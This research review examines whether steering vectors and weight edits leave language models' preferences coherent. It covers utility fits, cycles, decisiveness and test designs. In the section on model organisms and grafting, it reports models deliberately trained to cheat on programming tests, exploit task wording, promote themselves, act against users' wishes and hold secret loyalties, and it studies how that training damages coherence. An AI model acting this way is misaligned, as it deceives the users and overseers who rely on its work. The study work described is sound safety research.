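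In each prompt, a user is offered one sum now or another after a delay, and asks for a recommendation in a few words. The delayed sum is 1, 1.01, 1.1, 1.5, 2, 5, 10 or 100 times the immediate one. There are 12 delays, from an hour to ten years, and eight immediate sums, from $30 to $800. Mráz and Shenk ran all 768 combinations at steering strengths of 0, ±8, ±16, ±32, ±64 and ±128 in each layer. They switched off the model's reasoning and used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token.

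### The indifference multiplier

To summarise the replies at each delay, Mráz and Shenk estimate how many times larger the delayed sum must be for the model to be indifferent. They call this the area-equivalent indifference multiplier, or AEIM. Let q(m) be the share of replies that choose the immediate sum when the delayed one is m times as large. They average q over the range of multiples on a logarithmic scale, giving each tested multiple a weight w(m) equal to the part of the scale that lies closest to it. Since the multiples run from 1 to 100,

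AEIM = 100^A, where A = Σ w(m)·q(m) / Σ w(m).

If the model takes the money now at multiples up to 2 and waits at 5 and above, A is 0.25 and the AEIM is 3.16, the midpoint between 2 and 5 on a logarithmic scale. The AEIM is 100 for a model that always takes the money now, 1 for one that always waits, and about 10 for one that chooses at random.

When Mazeika and colleagues asked unsteered models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums later, they instead fitted a logistic curve at each delay. This method assumes that the model switches from one option to the other only once as the delayed sum grows. The AEIM doesn't depend on that assumption, but it may not reveal inconsistent choices. For example, a model that took the money now only when the delayed sum was exactly ten times as large, and waited at every other multiple, would have an unremarkable AEIM of about 4.5.

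### Larger shifts at higher strengths

Mráz and Shenk also show heatmaps of the choices at layer 40, with a cell for each combination of delay and multiple. Negative steering expands the region where the model takes the money now, and positive steering shrinks it. Both effects grow with steering strength. The geometric mean of the AEIM over the 12 delays was 2.67 without steering, 8.34 at −128 and 1.12 at +128.

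Steering shifted the model's preferences mostly at long delays. At −128 and a delay of ten years, the model chose the immediate sum in every usable reply, even when the delayed sum was 100 times as large. Waiting for that larger sum would have earned a return of 58 percent a year. At +128, the AEIM for the same delay was below 1.8, so the model would wait ten years for a return of less than 6 percent a year.

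Added noise can't explain these results on its own, because it would pull the share of replies that choose to wait towards 50 percent. Steering moved that share further from 50 percent, from 54.7 percent without steering to 36.3 percent at −128 and 80.4 percent at +128. Noise may have contributed to the AEIM's rise to 8.34, since it would pull the AEIM towards 10.

The fall to 36.3 percent could come from a tendency to answer "now" whatever the offer. But that tendency should have affected short delays at least as much as long ones, because the model had more delayed offers left to reject at short delays. The effect of steering in the positive direction is harder to interpret. The AEIM at short delays is probably close to 1 already, so a general tendency to answer "later" would also show up mainly at long delays.

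The prompt always mentions the immediate sum first, so an apparent preference for "now" could be a preference for the first option. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered a smaller Qwen model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one, two or five years, swapping the order of the options changed the answer in 94 to 100 percent of pairs. Without a deadline, it changed the answer in only 8 percent. The prompts in the steering experiment have no deadline, so order may matter less there, but steering could still create a position bias that the unsteered model lacks.

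### Random vectors and random sampling

As a control, Mráz and Shenk steered each layer with a random vector of the same length, perpendicular to the real one. They divided the average AEIM at −128 by the average at +128. A ratio of 1 means the two signs had the same effect. Across layers, the ratio ranged from 4.55 to 14.46 for the real vector and from 0.39 to 1.69 for the random ones.

The random vectors still had some effect on these choices, whereas Gilg and colleagues found none on Gemma's choices between tasks. The sign of a random vector is arbitrary, so a ratio of 0.39 is as large an effect as one of 2.56. The direction of the real vector clearly matters, since its smallest ratio is above 2.56 and all seven of its ratios are in the expected direction. But we can't tell from the ratio whether random vectors damage the model's choices. If both signs made the choices noisier, both AEIMs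 would move towards 10 and the ratio would stay near 1.

Mráz and Shenk repeated the experiment at fewer steering strengths, sampling five replies per prompt at a temperature of 0.8. The unsteered AEIM was 3.22, somewhat closer to the random value of 10 than under greedy decoding. The steered values are below.

| Layer | AEIM at −128 | AEIM at +128 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8.48 | 1.63 |
| 28 | 10.95 | 1.46 |
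| 32 | 15.20 | 1.10 |
| 36 | 12.08 | 1.12 |
| 40 | 7.84 | 1.18 |
| 44 | 10.08 | 2.36 |
| 48 | 15.11 | 2.09 |

Steering therefore doesn't depend on greedy decoding. The best layer varies by task. Layer 44 has the smallest ratio here, but it had the largest effect in another experiment, where the model chose between short-term and long-term answers to 100 new questions. The share of long-term answers differed by 59 percentage points between the best positive and best negative steering strengths. Random vectors changed this share by at most 5.6 points.

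### Unusable replies

Few replies to the money questions were unusable. At layer 40, Mráz and Shenk could not classify two of 768 replies (0.26 percent) at −128 and four of 768 (0.52 percent) at +128. They counted "it depends" as half a choice for each option, but such replies made up only 0.15 percent of the total.

Unusable replies were more common in the experiment with short-term and long-term answers. When the software could not identify which answer the model had chosen, it fell back on comparing the probabilities of the two answers. Mráz and Shenk left these cases out of the choice rates. With sampling at layer 44, the fallback rate was 6.6 percent without steering, 2.4 percent at −128 and 12.2 percent at +128.

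Among the remaining replies, the long-term share rose from 74.3 percent without steering to 91.4 percent at +128. If every unsteered fallback case was really a long-term choice and every one at +128 a short-term choice, the shares would be about 76 and 80 percent. Even under this extreme assumption, the long-term share would still rise, but by about 4 points instead of 17.

Strong steering can also make longer responses worse while short answers remain usable. Mráz and Shenk had the model plan multi-day trips and measured how many commonsense checks the plans passed. Moderate positive steering at layer 40 improved the pass rate, but +128 lowered it. Mráz and Shenk suggest that the text was starting to lose coherence at that strength, although almost all the replies about money were still usable.

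### What an orderly boundary would show

Preferences are monotone in amount and delay if more money or a shorter wait never makes an option less attractive. Such preferences should produce a single boundary on the heatmap, with the model waiting above it and taking the money now below it, and this boundary should never fall as the delay grows. If the boundary moved smoothly as steering got stronger, the vector would have changed how patient the model is without disrupting how it responds to money and time.

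*LLM economicus?* (2024) used a version of this check to test the competence of unsteered models. Researchers who study people use it to decide whose answers to analyse. They measure the amount of money now that a participant values as much as a fixed delayed reward, and expect this amount to fall as the delay grows. *You Cannot be Partially Pregnant* excludes participants if the amount ever rises. *Delay Discounting as an Index of Sustainable Behavior* tolerates a rise of up to 20 percent of the delayed reward.

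Either rule could be applied to a steered model, since the value is 1 divided by the AEIM. If the AEIM fell from 2 to 1.5 at a longer delay, the value would rise from 50 to 67 percent of the reward, and only the strict rule would reject that rise. However, the tolerant rule would miss large reversals in a model that discounts delayed rewards steeply. If the AEIM fell from 20 to 10, the value would rise only from 5 to 10 percent, even though half as much money would now be enough for the model to choose a longer wait.

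The published results are too limited for a full check, because the heatmaps cover one layer and average over the eight immediate sums, and Mráz and Shenk don't count reversals at each strength. They acknowledge that choices at a given delay can be "locally non-monotone", which is one reason they use the AEIM. Averaging did not create these reversals, because the average of eight series without reversals would have none either. Sampling noise didn't cause them, because the model used greedy decoding.

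Still, a reversal next to the boundary could be minor, because a tiny difference in probability can flip a greedy answer when the model is nearly indifferent. It would be more worrying if the model chose $500 in a day over $100 now, but then chose $100 now over $10,000 in a day. A count of reversals should therefore record each one's distance from the boundary.

A model can also pass the monotonicity test by making the same choice whatever the offer, as it could in the ladder experiment of Ajayi and colleagues. At steering strength −128, the ten-year choices are perfectly monotone because the model always took the immediate money. The test is most informative at strengths where the model still chooses each option some of the time at most delays.

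### Disorder without steering

Some Qwen models fail the check even without steering. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) fitted the log-odds of waiting as a weighted sum of the delay and the percentage gain from waiting. For Qwen3-4B with reasoning, a longer delay required a smaller gain to keep the model indifferent, when it should have required a larger one. Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern. This kind of fit gives only the overall direction of each effect, so it could miss local reversals.

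Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the delayed sum at which Qwen3-4B would switch from taking money now to waiting. They found such a sum for 26 of 27 questions when the model answered directly, but for only 10 when it reasoned first. They searched by repeatedly halving the range of possible sums, which finds one switching point efficiently but can't show whether there are others.

These results come from models smaller than Qwen3-32B, so they don't show how orderly its choices are. But they are a reason to count its reversals at zero steering strength too.

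Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B responded to steering in a more orderly way when it chose between a guaranteed sum and a gamble. A fear vector made the model gamble less, but it still gambled more often as the expected gain rose. A prompt asking it to act afraid almost eliminated gambling, whatever the expected gain.

### Monotonicity and transitivity

Even a perfectly orderly boundary would not establish transitivity, because every prompt in the Qwen3-32B experiment compares an immediate sum with a delayed one. The experiment never compares two delayed sums or two immediate ones, so no three options have all been compared with one another. Suppose the model prefers $100 now to $150 in a month, and $500 in a year to $100 now. Both choices can fit an orderly boundary, but if the model also preferred $150 in a month to $500 in a year, the three choices would form a cycle.

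A violation of monotonicity, on the other hand, would probably reveal a cycle. Suppose the model prefers $200 in a year to $100 now, but prefers $100 now to $500 in a year. It would almost certainly choose $500 over $200 if both came in a year, and that choice would complete a cycle. Adding such direct comparisons to the grid would make it a partial test of transitivity.

Tak and colleagues tested complete sets of three options while steering Qwen3-4B with vectors for anger, joy, sadness and fear, at five strengths from 25 to 45. The model's rationality score fell modestly as the steering got stronger, which they interpret as a partial loss of coherence.

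However, the score combines transitivity with three other tests. One checks whether the model gives the same answer when the order of the options is reversed. Another checks whether it switches only once between a guaranteed sum and a gamble as the gamble's odds improve. The third checks whether its preference between two gambles stays the same when both are mixed with the same third gamble. The score could therefore fall because the model became more sensitive to the order of the options, without any increase in cycles.

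## Refitting utilities after a model's weights are edited

None of the steering experiments so far refits utilities at each strength, but several studies refit them after editing a model's weights. These studies apply to steering only by analogy, because a weight edit is permanent, acts on every token and usually comes from further training on text. For both steering and weight edits, a smaller scale looks the same as more noise in the fitted utilities.

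### Training a model towards new utilities

Mazeika and colleagues propose utility control, which means changing a model's utilities themselves instead of only training it to give acceptable answers. As a case study, they trained a model towards the values of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced the model's political biases, including in scenarios outside the training data.

This is good evidence that training can move utilities in a chosen direction, and the carry-over suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of answers. But agreement with the assembly would not show that a single ranking fits the new choices. If the trained model agreed with the assembly on 80 percent of pairs, the other 20 percent could come from a slightly different ranking, or they could create loops, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

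The training target could itself be cyclic. If the assembly's preference on each pair is its majority vote, those preferences can form a loop even when every member's own preferences are consistent, as in Si's voting example. Training a model to copy those votes perfectly would then make it intransitive.

### Weaker preferences in models trained to misbehave

Safety researchers often train a model to show an unwanted trait so they can study it, and they call the result a model organism. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026, examines whether this training damages the rest of the model. It covers three collections of such models. Open Character Training gives models a character, such as poetic or loving. AuditBench gives them covert behaviours, such as secret loyalties. The third contains models that became broadly misaligned after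 training on narrowly harmful data.

Arcadia Alignment used the method of Mazeika and colleagues, with its own bank of 500 items, to measure decisiveness before and after the training. Almost every organism was significantly less decisive than the model it came from. In the third collection, this happened at every model size, though the drop was smaller in weaker models, which were less decisive to begin with. Most of the organisms still did well on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the change.

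The organisms did get worse at following instructions and predicting ordinary web text. One AuditBench model, trained to defer to users, used its thinking format correctly only 56 percent of the time, down from 100 percent. Some organisms also brought up material from their training documents unprompted. Of 18,584 completions from Qwen organisms, 15.2 percent mentioned the fictional AI system or laboratory that those documents describe. In a sample of 300 such mentions, 41 percent had no connection to the prompt, which implies that about 6 percent of all completions contained an unrelated mention.

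Several commenters on the note objected to calling the models damaged. A developer of AuditBench said the team had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning, in a new chat format with no thinking tags, which probably explains the broken thinking. Another commenter argued that MMLU scores fell very little except in models trained for traits such as humour or flattery, which should be expected to follow precise instructions less well. The same commenter thought predicting web text was a poor test for a model trained as an assistant, but conceded that decisiveness "maybe points at something real".

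These objections weaken the evidence from the benchmarks more than the evidence from the fitted utilities. It is easy to see why training a model to be humorous would make it ignore a formatting instruction, but not why it would weaken the model's preferences among hundreds of unrelated items. The change of chat format might still explain the weaker preferences, because a forced choice in an unfamiliar format could confuse a model. However, a later study found an even larger drop in Llama-3.3-70B, which has no thinking format to disrupt, so this is less likely to be a general explanation.

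### Two ways to train on the same documents

Nutter and colleagues used the same 500 items in that study. They trained models on about 40,000 invented documents for each of four AuditBench behaviours, such as protecting animals even against the user's wishes or promoting themselves in borderline cases.

They compared two ways of doing this. Direct training uses the documents to train the finished assistant. Grafting uses them to train an earlier version of the model, from before its assistant training, and then adds the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant.

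The table gives averages over the four behaviours. The behaviour score measures how clearly the model shows the trained behaviour, and the capability score is the average score on tests of knowledge, science, instruction following and tool use. All scores run from 0 to 100 except those in the last column, which are explained below.

| Model | Behaviour | Capability | Decisiveness | Implied spread of utilities |
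|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, unedited | 24.5 | 80.7 | 65.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, direct training | 60.9 | 75.1 | 33.4 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted | 53.6 | 77.6 | 44.5 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, unedited | 27.2 | 78.6 | 84.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, direct training | 74.6 | 72.7 | 41.6 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, grafted | 42.5 | 72.8 | 73.3 | 2.2 |

The two edited versions of Llama have the same capability score, but their decisiveness differs by 32 points. Ordinary benchmarks are therefore a poor measure of how strong a model's remaining preferences are.

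Decisiveness flattens out near 100, which makes falls from different starting points hard to compare. Nutter and colleagues give each option's utility a fixed standard deviation of 1. If the mean utilities of the 500 items follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, decisiveness on a scale from 0 to 1 works out at

(2/π) · arctan(s).

The last column of the table gives the s that each score implies. By this estimate, grafting roughly halved the spread of utilities relative to the noise in both models, although decisiveness fell by 21 points in Qwen and 12 in Llama. Direct training cut the relative spread to about a third of its original size in Qwen and less than a fifth in Llama.

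Nutter and colleagues also plot the strength of the fitted preferences across all pairs. After direct training, the strengths are spread more evenly between weak and strong, which Nutter and colleagues interpret as preference strength being distributed at random. However, a perfect ranking can produce the same plot, because when s is 1 the formula spreads the choice probabilities exactly evenly between 0 and 1, even though every option has a fixed place in the ranking.

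Nutter and colleagues randomised the order of the options but did not correct the fit for order effects, so a stronger position bias could also explain part of the fall.

### Did the edit do too much, or do it badly?

The grafted Llama shows the trained behaviour much less than the directly trained one, so it may have kept its preferences only because the edit changed it less. A second experiment gives better evidence. Nutter and colleagues taught Qwen3-14B five false claims and stopped the direct training when the model believed them about as strongly as the grafted model did. Belief was 84 percent after direct training and 82 percent after grafting, but decisiveness fell from 65.3 before the edit to 33.1 after direct training and 60.1 after grafting. In this experiment, direct training also reduced capability far more than grafting did, so the weaker preferences came with general damage.

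In OLMo-3-32B, an open model whose developers released its intermediate versions, grafting the animal-welfare behaviour did not reduce decisiveness, which was 61.3 in the final assistant and 63.4 after grafting. When Nutter and colleagues instead trained the edit on a version that had already started assistant training, decisiveness fell to between 31.9 and 44.2. The grafted model again showed the behaviour less clearly, scoring 42.4 compared with 57.0 when the edit was trained on the final assistant.

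Later training can also remove the advantage of grafting. Nutter and colleagues then trained the Llama models on example conversations to hide their behaviour. Afterwards, the grafted models were less decisive than the directly trained ones, at 44.8 against 52.6. How much a weight edit reduces decisiveness therefore depends on which version of the model the edit comes from and what training follows.

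The same caution applies to individual scores, because the confidence intervals for decisiveness reflect the choice of items but not how much the result would change if the researchers repeated the training. The four behaviours give some idea of this variation. In Qwen, decisiveness after grafting ranges from 35.2 for a model that is too optimistic with certain users to 52.8 for one that cheats on programming tests.

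### Decisiveness and cycles can change separately

For Qwen3-14B, Nutter and colleagues also estimate cycle probability from the model's actual choice probabilities rather than the fitted ones, so the estimate is a partial check on the fit.

| Qwen3-14B | Decisiveness | Cycle probability |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 65.3 | 11.6% |
| Grafted | 44.5 | 13.5% |
| Grafted, then trained to hide the behaviour | 47.7 | 16.7% |
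| Direct training | 33.4 | 18.0% |
| Direct training, then trained to hide the behaviour | 45.9 | 17.2% |

In the first stage of training, the less decisive models had more cycles, as one would expect if the edits made choices noisier. This pattern did not hold in the second stage, where the grafted models became slightly more decisive but their cycle probability rose by about 3 points. The cycle probability of the directly trained models hardly fell, even though they became much more decisive.

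Decisiveness and cycle probability also disagree in the results for individual behaviours. The model grafted with the animal-welfare behaviour had a decisiveness of only 39.1, but its cycle probability was 11.4 percent, almost the same as the unedited model's. The two grafts with the highest decisiveness must have an average cycle probability of about 14 percent, since the overall mean is 13.5 percent. Ranking the four grafts by decisiveness would therefore put the animal-welfare model among the two least coherent, although it had the lowest cycle probability of the four.

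These percentages are not comparable with the lower figure, below 1 percent, that Mazeika and colleagues report for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues sampled triples at random, while Nutter and colleagues took items next to each other in the fitted ranking, where cycles are more likely because preferences between the items are weak. With 500 items, neighbours have almost equal fitted utilities, so the fitted model predicts a cycle probability close to 25 percent for them.

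Even the directly trained models are well below that. Qwen's choices between neighbouring items are therefore more orderly than the fitted utilities suggest. One possible reason is that the fit uses about 50 comparisons per item, which may be too few to rank close items correctly. Items that the fit places side by side could then be further apart in the model's actual choices.

The rise from 11.6 to 18.0 percent still means that preferences within triples became less transitive. The model may now answer close comparisons less consistently, or a minority of triples may contain strong cycles while the rest have barely changed. A count of majority cycles would help distinguish these explanations, and a correlation between the old and new utilities would show whether the ranking changed.

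### Scaling a weight edit up and down

An experimenter can also vary the strength of a weight edit by adding αΔ to the weights, where Δ is the learned change and α is any multiplier, much as a steering experiment adds a multiple of a vector. Most of the grafting results use α = 1, but Nutter and colleagues varied α in one experiment on Qwen3-14B. They trained models on conversations containing bad medical or risky financial advice, then asked eight harmless questions and counted broadly misaligned answers. A language model also rated whether each answer was coherent.

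| Edit and training data | Misaligned answers at α = 1 | Highest reported rate at a larger α |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, medical | 15.0% | – |
| Direct, financial | 17.0% | – |
| Grafted, medical | 0.13% | 15.8% at α = 3 |
| Grafted, financial | 0% | 12.2% at α = 2.5 |

Raising α above 1 in the directly trained models also produced more misaligned answers, but coherence quickly fell. With the medical data, it was below 80 percent by α = 1.25. The grafted models' coherence scores were 92 and 87 percent around their peak rates of misalignment and declined only beyond those peaks. The same nominal strength can therefore be too much for one edit and too little to have a visible effect with another, even in the same model. Steering vectors vary in a similar way.

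The coherence rating here measures output validity. Nutter and colleagues did not track decisiveness in this sweep, so the sweep does not show whether preferences weaken before the text degrades. Refitting the utilities at each α would be the closest equivalent of the missing steering experiment. It might help predict that experiment's result, because Xu and colleagues found that weight edits and steering vectors produce similar response curves.

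### Contradictory answers to the same question

Low decisiveness may only mean that the model no longer has strong preferences about the items, rather than indicating noise or damage. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) try to rule out indifference by asking 175 short questions that either involve high stakes or have a clear answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. The model may answer at any length and can say that it has no preference.

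They put each question to a model 20 times. Another language model then sorted the 20 answers into groups, so that no single person could sincerely hold positions from two different groups. If a share p of the answers falls into each group, the spread is the entropy

H = −Σ p ln p,

and e^H gives the effective number of positions. A model that always takes the same position scores 1, and one that splits evenly between two scores 2. A single dissenting answer out of 20 gives about 1.2.

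Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions per question. Narrowly trained versions of GPT-4.1 averaged more, and the one trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4. GPT-4.1 took the same position all 20 times it was asked to describe itself, while the insecure-code version gave five incompatible identities.

For some of these models, a loss of general ability could explain the contradictions. On a test of school mathematics, accuracy fell from 94 to 78 percent in the insecure-code model and to 74 percent in one trained to exploit the wording of its tasks. But a version trained on harmless-looking facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography scored 95 percent and still contradicted itself. In the decisiveness results, too, a model can keep its test scores while its attitudes become unstable.

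Graham and colleagues acknowledge that their idea of a clear-cut question resembles what AI companies already train for, which may favour the companies' own models. They also relied mainly on one model as the judge, although a second model agreed with it on whether there was more than one position in 92 percent of answer sets. The damage seems to depend on how narrow the training data is. When they mixed ordinary data into two sets of politically slanted economics answers, contradictions returned to the original model's level, though they tried this only a few times.

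The biography model also gives something close to a fixed answer. It was as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. Testing only with questions about the model's own identity would have made this look like a stable persona.

A model's replies can contradict one another without its preferences being intransitive. A model that switches identity between replies might have consistent preferences within each identity. Its pooled choices would then be a mixture of rankings of the kind Chawla and colleagues describe, which can form a cycle. The 175 questions cannot reveal such a cycle because they do not compare the same options with one another. To look for one, an experimenter could have the model state its identity before each choice and fit separate utilities for each identity.

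## How experimenters choose a strength, and what their checks miss

Most experimenters choose a steering strength by checking that the model still writes readable text. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* describes the usual practice as "ad hoc tuning", but three papers from 2026 set out explicit rules. These rules are reasonable ways to avoid gibberish, but none tests whether a steered model's choices are consistent with each other.

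### Three rules based on text

Berg and Kaiser look for the strongest dose at which a model writes coherent passages whose tone has measurably changed. They generate a batch of passages at each candidate dose, in both the positive and the negative direction. A program rejects any passage that has fewer than four words, repeats more than half of its three-word sequences, or uses fewer than five different words per 20. At least 75 percent of the passages must pass. They run the passages through the unsteered model and measure how far the activations lie along the steering vector. The average must differ from that of unsteered passages, in the intended direction, by at least twice its standard error. They keep the strongest dose that passes both tests in both directions. If one direction never passes the second test, they use its strongest coherent dose.

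The chosen doses, as fractions of the residual stream's root-mean-square norm, are 0.15 for Gemma-3-27B, 0.30 for OLMo-2-32B and three Qwen models, 0.60 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.70 for Mistral-Small-24B. Gemma and Mistral are also at the two extremes of Liu's collapse points. Gilg and colleagues stopped at 0.06 on the same Gemma model, but they steered different tokens at a different layer.

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards 36 writing preferences, such as rhyme or sarcasm. For each preference, they multiplied a difference-of-means vector by 1 to 5 at two layers, and tested each combination of layer and multiplier on five questions. GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Among the combinations with an average coherence of at least 75,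 they kept the one with the highest trait score, then tried multipliers up to 0.5 above and below it in steps of 0.1. The search ended early if the trait score reached 90 with coherence still at least 75.

The resulting multiples range from 0.5 to 5.5. Qwen's vectors are on average about seven times as long as Llama's, so the same multiple adds a much longer vector to Qwen.

Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Chatbots*, steer a chatbot's recommendations, for example towards luxury or towards a low budget. They measure the effect E by comparing the chatbot's text with two sets of customer reviews, one for expensive businesses and one for cheap ones. They then adjust it for perplexity (PPL), which is higher when a model finds a text less probable:

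(E(d) − E(0)) / (PPL(d) / PPL(0)),

where d is the steering strength. If a stronger dose raises the change in E from 0.10 to 0.15 but doubles the perplexity, the adjusted effect falls from 0.10 to 0.075. Bo and colleagues use this measure to estimate a working range for each model, without a numerical cut-off. The range is about ±10 for a small StableLM model and Qwen2.5-7B, and ±30 for Mistral-7B and two Gemma-2 models. They tested nothing beyond ±30, so the last three models may tolerate more.

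### What readable text leaves open

All three rules score one piece of text at a time, so, like the coherence check on Gemma, they can miss cyclic preferences among tasks that the model carries out well. They can also miss random choices or a habit of always choosing the first task.

Some of these checks can't be used on forced choices. Berg and Kaiser's program would reject every reply of "A" or "B" because it has fewer than four words. By contrast, a perplexity check would make a fixed answer look like an improvement in quality, because a steered model that always answers "A" with near certainty has close to the minimum perplexity on that answer.

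A steering strength can also pass these thresholds and still damage some of the output. Berg and Kaiser's rule allows one passage in four to be degenerate. Five answers can average 75 for coherence even if one scores zero, as long as the other four score 94. Subbiah and colleagues found that some of their vectors still produced incoherent text after tuning. When they applied two tuned vectors at different layers, average coherence was only about 41 in Qwen and 48 in Llama.

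Steering can make a model's answer go wrong while leaving it readable, as one of Berg and Kaiser's control experiments shows. They built vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow, and gave them the same length as the vector for positive feeling at its chosen dose. They then asked each model to choose between the two words while the vector was active. Adding the vector should favour one word and subtracting it should favour the other, but in five of the 21 combinations of model and concept, both moved the answer in the same direction. Gemma's log-odds for "indoor" over "outdoor" fell from 13.1 without steering to 6.9 with the indoor vector added and to 2.7 with it subtracted. The dose had passed the text checks with a different vector, but repeating the checks with these vectors would have missed the problem, because both words are valid answers.

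A valid letter may not express a preference. Tak and colleagues publish the reasoning of Qwen3-8B steered with a fear vector at a strength of 100, the top of the range they had selected to balance text quality against effect. The model had to choose between $105 tomorrow and $100 today. Its reasoning repeatedly returned to whether it was supposed to pick the worse option, and it finally answered "B", the $100 today. Software would record this as a preference for the immediate money, although the model may have picked B as the worse option.

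Dong and colleagues limit the change in d′. This rule is better suited to choices, but it too can miss a preference cycle among a few options.

### The closest existing studies

No known study has refitted utilities for a set of options at several activation-steering strengths and counted the cycles. Tak and colleagues come closest. Besides their combined rationality score, they fitted a curve for the value of money to Qwen3-4B's choices at several strengths of a fear vector. The choice is between a sure sum S and a chance p of winning G. In their general model, the log-odds of gambling are

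τ(w(p)·G^ρ − S^ρ) + b,

where w(p) is the weight the model gives to the probability, τ is its sensitivity to the difference in value, and b is a general tendency to gamble. A lower ρ means that extra money adds less value.

As steering got stronger, the utility exponent ρ fell smoothly from about 0.95 to about 0.8. If the model weights outcomes by their stated probabilities, this lowers the value of a 50 percent chance of $100 from $48 to $42. In a separate test, the weight on losses relative to gains rose from about 1 to 1.5. These are orderly changes in the utility of money. At high enough strengths, however, the choices became less sensitive to differences in expected value. This fits the decay formula of Xu and colleagues, which predicts that preferences first shift and later weaken.

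The fitted curves can't show a cycle, because they give every sum and gamble a value, which ranks them all. Tak and colleagues tested triples for transitivity, but a model that always gives the same answer can pass. In one of their examples, the model chooses between lying to save a life (A) and telling a truth that leads to a death (B), then between staying silent (A) and telling the truth (B), then between lying (A) and staying silent (B). Always answering "A" would rank lying first, silence second and the truth last, which is transitive. Only their separate test with reversed options would detect the fixed answer.

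Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, steered language models with prompts instead of vectors and estimated their preferences before and after. They asked each model for the probability that a patient was ill and, separately, whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. From the answers they estimated how heavily the model penalized a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. They then told the models to use particular penalties, estimated the penalties again and compared the new estimates with both the original estimates and the requested penalties. All the models had difficulty adopting the requested penalties. The same two comparisons would be useful for activation steering, because preferences can move away from the original without moving towards the target.

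*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) tested steering on a choice between two projects, one clearly more valuable than the other. Increasing the model's internal feature for risk aversion never changed its choice of the more valuable project at any strength tested, whereas increasingly forceful prompts to avoid risk eventually made it choose the worse one. The steering result is encouraging, but a model that no longer uses the information in the options could also give the same answer every time. Ruling this out would require other choices in which the right answer varies, with the options presented in both orders.

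### A test based on choices

A direct test could use 40 options, which form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. Presenting each pair in both orders, ten times per order, takes 15,600 choices at each steering strength. Comparing every pair lets the experimenter test every triple, which the 150 scattered pairs in the main experiment of Gilg and colleagues do not allow. Each option appears in 780 choices, so the standard error of its overall win rate is below 2 percentage points. The standard error for a single pair, with 20 replies, can reach 11 points. If the replies are single letters, the experimenter can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" from 1,560 prompts instead, but a model that reasons before answering still requires sampling.

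The test needs two arms. In one, the experimenter always adds the vector to the tokens of the same 20 options. This gives 190 pairs with two steered options, 400 with one and 190 with none. Choice rates for the pairs with none should match those measured without steering, apart from sampling noise. If they don't, something is wrong with the set-up.

The unsteered options also help distinguish added noise from utilities that have really moved closer together. The two look the same when every option is steered. Suppose the steered options keep their mean utilities but the standard deviation of each one's noise doubles from 1 to 2. When a steered option faces an unsteered one, the standard deviation of their combined noise rises from √2 to √5, so the steered option's results depend only 63 percent as strongly on its opponent's utility. If the steered options' utilities had moved closer together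 without extra noise, their results would depend on the unsteered opponent's utility as strongly as before. This assumes that the vector doesn't disturb how the model processes the unsteered option.

In the second arm, the experimenter adds the vector to the whole prompt, which is more likely to make the model give a fixed answer. If the utilities stay coherent in the first arm but not in the second, the usable range applies only to steering individual options.

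Steering with random vectors of the same length shows how much of the change comes from the vector's direction. If they reduce coherence just as much, the damage comes mainly from the size of the push. With three random vectors, the real vector would have the largest effect by luck one time in four. With 24, the number Berg and Kaiser used in their main test with fixed text, that chance falls to one in 25. Running all 24 at every strength would take a lot of compute, so an experimenter might use them only near the apparent limit.

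To test whether one ranking predicts new choices, the experimenter fits utilities to 80 percent of the pairs at each strength and predicts the other 156. The experimenter then compares held-out accuracy with the best score that the noise allows. This ceiling is hard to estimate from 20 replies per pair. The share of replies that agree with each pair's majority gives an estimate that is too high. Even for a model that chooses at random, it gives 59 percent instead of 50. Using half of the replies to predict the other half gives an estimate that is too low, because ten replies sometimes pick the wrong favourite. The true ceiling should lie between the two estimates. If accuracy and its ceiling fall together, the choices have become noisier but may still follow one ranking. If accuracy falls well below both estimates, the fitted ranking no longer describes the choices.

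**Have the utilities moved as intended?** The experimenter needs to compare the steered utilities with the unsteered ones and with a target fixed in advance. The target could come from the unsteered model under a prompt that asks for the same change. Cho made a similar comparison with the unsteered order to test whether steering preserved it. A lower correlation with the unsteered utilities and a higher one with the target would be good evidence that steering controlled the change. If both correlations fell while held-out accuracy stayed near its ceiling, the model's new ranking would be coherent but not the intended one, which would be evidence of poor control rather than incoherence.

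**Have preferences weakened?** Preferences can weaken without changing the correlation, as may have happened to the word-order preferences that Yang and colleagues studied. A drop in decisiveness can reveal this. But decisiveness can also drop when steering shifts preferences cleanly, so a drop counts against a steering strength only if the first arm shows that noise has grown or if random vectors cause a similar drop.

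To check whether a steered model still answers the question, experimenters can show each pair of options in both orders and compare the choice rates. This reveals whether the model gives a fixed answer, such as "A", regardless of which option comes first. A position bias much larger than the unsteered model's is evidence against using that steering strength, even if the choices still reflect a ranking despite the bias. Experimenters also need the share of refusals and unreadable replies, because a model may refuse mainly when it dislikes both options, and leaving out those refusals could make the remaining choices look more orderly. A low, stable share is evidence in favor of using that strength.

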